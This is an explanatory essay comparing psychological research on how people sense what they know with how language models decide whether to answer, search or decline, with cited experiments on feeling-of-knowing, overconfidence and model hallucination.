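A model that can consult an outside source no longer has to store every fact in its parameters. *T1* (2025), a paper on small models that use tools, proves this for the simple case of deciding whether a + b = c. A model with access to a program that checks sums need not retain any information about the individual sums in its training data. Addition follows a rule that a model could learn anyway, but the same approach works for birthdays if a reliable database contains them. The errors then depend on whether the model finds the right entry and reads it correctly.

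Recognition still matters if the model has to decide when to search. If it searched only for names it did not recognise and used 2 bits per name for recognition, it would wrongly recognise at least a quarter of unknown names and answer without searching for them.

Chrome used its Bloom filter the other way round, running the full check when the filter found a match. A chatbot could do the same by running a search to check any answer it classes as known, and declining to answer otherwise. A false match would then lead to an unnecessary search instead of a false answer, but the chatbot would have to search before almost every factual answer.

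## How do people sense what they do not know, and do models do it in the same way?

People also have to decide whether to answer from memory or look something up. In *Knowledge and memory*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2025) describes asking Claude how to do something with a Ruby library. Claude invented three commands in a row. Sloan writes that most Ruby programmers would have guessed the same ones if pressed. Sloan, however, found "no record of ever learning them" and so had not guessed.

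Sloan thinks people remember both facts and the experience of learning them. Even a fact whose source they have forgotten keeps "some tag, some tether" that a guess lacks. Language models have no memory of learning anything, and Sloan thinks this is why they hallucinate. One programmer's introspection is weak evidence, but we can test the idea using experiments on metamemory (people's awareness and judgement of their own memory), which psychologists have studied since the 1960s.

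### What a missing memory tells people

In *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge* (Gentner and Collins, 1981), the researchers asked a man whether he had ever shaken hands with Richard Nixon. He was sure he had not, because "It's not something that one would forget." He assumed he would remember shaking Nixon's hand, so he took the lack of a memory as evidence that it had not happened.

Not remembering an event is stronger evidence that it didn't happen if the event would have been memorable. Suppose a man's job gave him a 10% chance of meeting a president and a 10% chance of meeting a certain junior diplomat. If he had met them, he would have a 99% chance of remembering the president and a 30% chance of remembering the diplomat. If he remembers neither, the chance that he met the president falls to about 0.1%, but the chance that he met the diplomat falls only to about 7%.

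Gentner and Collins found that people reason roughly like this. Fourteen students read short stories and rated how likely it was that a character had had some experience, from −5 (certainly not) to 5 (certainly). In one story, a niece had seen an oriole and a starling, and the students rated how likely it was that she had ever seen a robin. Other versions added that she did not remember seeing one, or replaced the robin with a wren, a less memorable bird.

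| What the story says about memory | Average rating, memorable experiences | Average rating, less memorable experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| The character does not remember it | −0.97 | −0.59 |

The students also gave more weight to a missing memory if the story described the character as an expert on the subject. However, they were judging characters in stories, so the experiment shows what people believe about memory rather than how they search their own.

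### Fast "don't know" answers

People often answer "don't know" quickly, which suggests that they don't have to search their whole memory before giving up. In *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, older adults took 11.4 seconds on average to answer "don't know", compared with about 18 seconds for right answers, wrong answers and "don't remember".

In *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (1983), Anderson describes a 1981 experiment in which Glucksberg and McCloskey asked people whether they knew certain facts, such as that John has the rifle. People answered "don't know" faster when they had learned nothing about John and the rifle than when they had memorised a sentence stating that it is not known whether John has the rifle.

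Anderson explains this with a theory in which each word in a question activates the memories connected to it, and the activation spreads. People wait briefly to see whether the activation from "John" meets the activation from "rifle", and answer "don't know" if it does not. When the two meet, people have to check what they have found, which takes longer, even if it is a memorised statement that the answer is unknown.

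This partly supports Sloan, because it suggests that people can notice when nothing relevant comes to mind. But a missing connection between two ideas is different from a missing memory of learning something. The speed of a "don't know" answer may also depend on how familiar the question is. In six experiments that extended this work to stories, *Knowing that you don't know* found that the two were related.

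### Two theories of the feeling of knowing

People can also sense that they know something they cannot recall, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether this feeling is accurate in two experiments, one with 22 people and one with 16. Participants tried to answer questions, predicted whether they would recognise the answers they could not recall, and then took a multiple-choice test. Their predictions were fairly accurate, and Koriat (1995) notes that many later studies replicated the result.

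People also act on this feeling. Nelson and colleagues found that the stronger it was, the longer people searched their memory before giving up without an answer. This did not hold when they gave a wrong answer.

*How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) sets out two main theories of where the feeling comes from. In the direct-access theory, which Hart favoured, the mind can check whether a memory exists without retrieving it. Koriat compares this to looking for a file's name in a computer's directory without opening the file.

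In the inference theory, people estimate whether they know something from cues rather than from such a directory. The cues include how familiar the question seems and how much comes to mind when they try to answer it. The estimate is usually right because these cues usually accompany real knowledge. If the theory is correct, researchers should be able to create a false feeling of knowing by changing the cues without changing what people have learned.

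### Familiar questions with unknown answers

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, used arithmetic to test how people sense whether they know an answer. They showed people problems such as 23 × 27 repeatedly, until people began to remember some of the answers. Each time, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, too little time to retrieve it first. They chose well overall. But when the researchers changed the sign in a familiar problem, from multiplication to addition or the reverse, people were just as likely to think they knew the answer, although they had never learned it.

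People might have mistaken the new problem for the old one and started to recall the old answer. To rule this out, Schunn, Reder and colleagues made some problems familiar without giving people much chance to learn the answers (*To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, 1997). On five of every seven appearances, these problems vanished as soon as people chose whether to recall the answer or calculate it. Their choices still depended on how familiar the problem was, rather than on whether they could recall an answer.

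Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. In the 19 people they analysed, the recordings for successful retrievals differed from those for calculations as early as 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared. Other research links conscious recollection of past events to activity between 400 and 800 milliseconds. The quick feeling of knowing therefore seems to begin before people could recall an occasion on which they learned the answer. This is evidence against Sloan's explanation, at least for this kind of judgement.

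People's attempts to retrieve an answer from memory succeeded only 20% to 45% of the time, depending on the stage of the experiment. But a correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5, so even people who could always calculate the answer correctly would score more on average by trying to retrieve it whenever their chance of success was above 10%. Like models, people may therefore guess more often when the scoring rewards it.

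A feeling of knowing can also change without any change in recall. Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn pairs of words and later recall the second word when they saw the first. Rating the first word for pleasantness beforehand made people more certain that they knew its partner, but they recalled it no more often. Producing the second word themselves instead of reading it improved their recall without making them more certain. The results were less clear for general-knowledge questions, where exposure to either the question's terms or the answer raised the feeling of knowing.

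### Judging by how much comes to mind

Koriat tested a different cue, the amount of information people recall. Thirty students each saw 40 four-letter strings, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they named colours for 18 seconds, then reported any letters they remembered. They earned a point for each correct letter but lost all the points for that string if they reported a wrong one, which discouraged guessing. They then estimated their chance of picking the string from a list of eight, and took that test.

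| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average estimated chance | Strings correctly picked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

The students' estimates rose with the number of letters they reported, even when the extra letters were wrong. Koriat compared groups of answers with the same number of correct letters. The group with more wrong letters had the higher estimates in 19 of 20 comparisons, but it did worse on the test in 15 of the 20 and tied in one.

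The estimates were still useful, because 89% of the letters the students reported were correct. When a student correctly picked only one of two strings, one with a high estimate and one with a low estimate, it was the high-estimate string about 78% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.85 reported for models on factual questions, partly because it leaves out ties. But it suggests that people's sense of their own memory is also far from perfect.

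According to Koriat, people detect that something has come to mind, not whether it is correct, and this usually works because most of what comes to mind is correct. It fails on questions that bring the same wrong answer to many people's minds, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia. In an earlier experiment, Koriat had people match English words with foreign ones. They were more confident in right answers than wrong ones on words that most people matched correctly, but more confident in wrong answers on words that most people got wrong.

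These experiments favour inference over direct access. People seem to decide quickly whether to search memory based on how familiar the question is, while a slower judgement can also use whatever the search brings up. Having no memory of learning a command could be a cue for that slower judgement, so Sloan may still be partly right.

### When people misjudge what they know

The tag that Sloan describes can be wrong. In Koriat's experiment, two students each reported four letters that were all wrong, and their average estimate was 90%. Both had given the exact letters of the previous string, so they remembered letters they had seen but had lost track of when they saw them.

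In *The illusory knowledge effect*, people studied factual statements and then took a general-knowledge test. Some had to write only the answers they would have known without studying, and they wrote about 20% too many. Others had to write only the answers they had just learned, and they wrote about the right number. People may hold information about a fact's source but use it only when the question directs them to it. Similarly, a model's activations can contain signals that its replies do not reflect.

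Brain damage can impair people's sense of what they know much more severely. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking, sometimes describe events that never happened without meaning to deceive anyone, which doctors call confabulation. Paynter and colleagues also cite studies in which patients with Alzheimer's disease or frontal lobe damage were worse than healthy people at predicting whether they would recognise something they had failed to recall.

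Healthy people also claim to know things that do not exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning asked people how well they knew financial terms, some of them invented, such as "annualized credit". Those who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms. In a later experiment, warning people that some terms were invented did not remove this tendency. Taking an easy geography quiz also made people feel more expert and claim to know more places that did not exist.

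This seems to conflict with the students' belief that an expert's failure to remember something is especially good evidence. An expert who recalls nothing about a financial term should be more likely than others to reject it. But "annualized" and "credit" are both familiar to anyone who knows finance, so the invented term may bring a lot to mind. Koriat's theory would then predict a false feeling of knowing. People may also claim knowledge to protect their image of themselves as experts. A high rating does not show that they could have defined the term.

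### Which errors are alike in people and models?

The closest match between people and models is between the arithmetic experiments and Claude's false answer about Andrej Karpathy. People who had seen 23 × 27 many times felt that they knew 23 + 27, and Claude recognised Karpathy's name and then credited him with someone else's paper. In both cases, something familiar in the question encouraged an answer from memory, even though the answer wasn't there. The evidence concerns the cause as well as the outcome, since researchers could change the response by manipulating familiarity in people and the corresponding features in Claude.

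A person who tries to remember something and finds nothing can stop. Most of the letters reported by students in Koriat's study were correct because the students could leave blanks. A model can also decline to answer, but it rarely does once it has started a sentence that needs a name or a date.

Associations can mislead both people and models. In an experiment by Anderson and a colleague, people learned pairs of sentences such as "The doctor touched the debutante" and "The doctor amused the lawyer", then judged whether two words came from the same sentence. They were slower and less accurate at rejecting "touched" and "lawyer", which are linked through the doctor, than at rejecting words with no such link. Llama 3 made a similar mistake when it drew on a real association between a person and the wrong city. But people slowed down, which Anderson takes as a sign that they were checking the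 link before rejecting it. An ordinary language model passes every token through the same layers, so it cannot take longer over a doubtful one unless it writes out its reasoning.

Misleading information also has similar effects on people and models. Students in Koriat's study became more confident when they recalled wrong letters, and misleading hints raised P(IK), an Anthropic model's estimate of whether it could answer a question. But nobody has shown that the model used the hints the way people use recalled letters.

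Some other similarities are only in the outcome. People and models can both give confident answers without the knowledge to support them, but we cannot infer a shared cause from that. An invented birthday can look like a patient's confabulation, but the patient has a damaged memory, whereas a base model invents a date because its training rewarded doing so. A self-described expert may claim to know the made-up term "annualized credit" to protect a reputation, while a chatbot may claim to know it because plausible answers earned higher scores in training.

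### People and models on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models more directly, by asking both how confident they are on the same tasks. The models were versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that are now old. The tasks were predicting American football results and Oscar winners, identifying drawings, and answering questions about trivia and university life. Each study included between 109 and 502 people.

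Both people and models tended to be overconfident. The models' confidence matched their accuracy about as well as people's did, and slightly better on average. The main difference was that people adjusted their estimates of their performance after the task, while ChatGPT and Gemini often failed to. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 drawings and on average got fewer than one right, but afterwards it estimated that it had got about 14 right.

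People may do better here because they remember how hard each attempt felt. Koriat argues that ease of recall is a cue, since correct information usually comes to mind more easily. A model can reread its answers, but the text does not show how probable each one was. The model can still access the activations behind those answers through attention, so it may have this information without using it. These results show that people and models can have similarly accurate confidence, but they cannot show that both arrive at it in the same way.

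People also have to judge how much a model knows. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers changed the explanations to express the model's internal confidence. Taking length as a sign of correctness resembles what Koriat's students did with letters, except that the information came from a model's reply rather than their own memory.

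### Can a model remember where it learned a fact?

Sloan is right that ordinary training gives a model no memory of learning a fact. A person who learns a Ruby command from a tutorial might later remember the tutorial and why they needed the command.

Khalifa and colleagues, and later Huang and colleagues, trained models to name the document a fact came from. This gives a fact something like Sloan's tag, but the model has to produce the tag from the same parameters as the fact, so it can invent both. The tag also takes up memory, since identifying one of a million documents takes about 20 bits, more than twice the 8.5 bits needed for a birthday. The tag's main advantage is that a user or a program can check the fact against the document.

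A model may also retain some trace of when it learned something. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts about different names, one set after another. A probe on the model's activations could distinguish names learned early from names learned late with about 90% accuracy. After further training, the model could report when it had learned a name about 80% of the time, even for names left out of that further training. All these names had appeared in the original six sets, so the result does not show that the model could use such a trace to recognise a name it had never learned.

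Researchers could test Sloan's explanation directly by training two copies of a model on the same facts, one with source labels and one without, then asking both about equally obscure facts that neither had seen. If memory of the source helps as Sloan proposes, the copy with labels should decline more of these questions without declining more of the questions it can answer.

Most of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-5-mini declined were ones it would have got wrong, even though it had no memory of learning the answers to the others. Recent results like this make Sloan look too pessimistic in expecting hallucination to remain a huge problem until a model "lives" in the world and builds up experiences.
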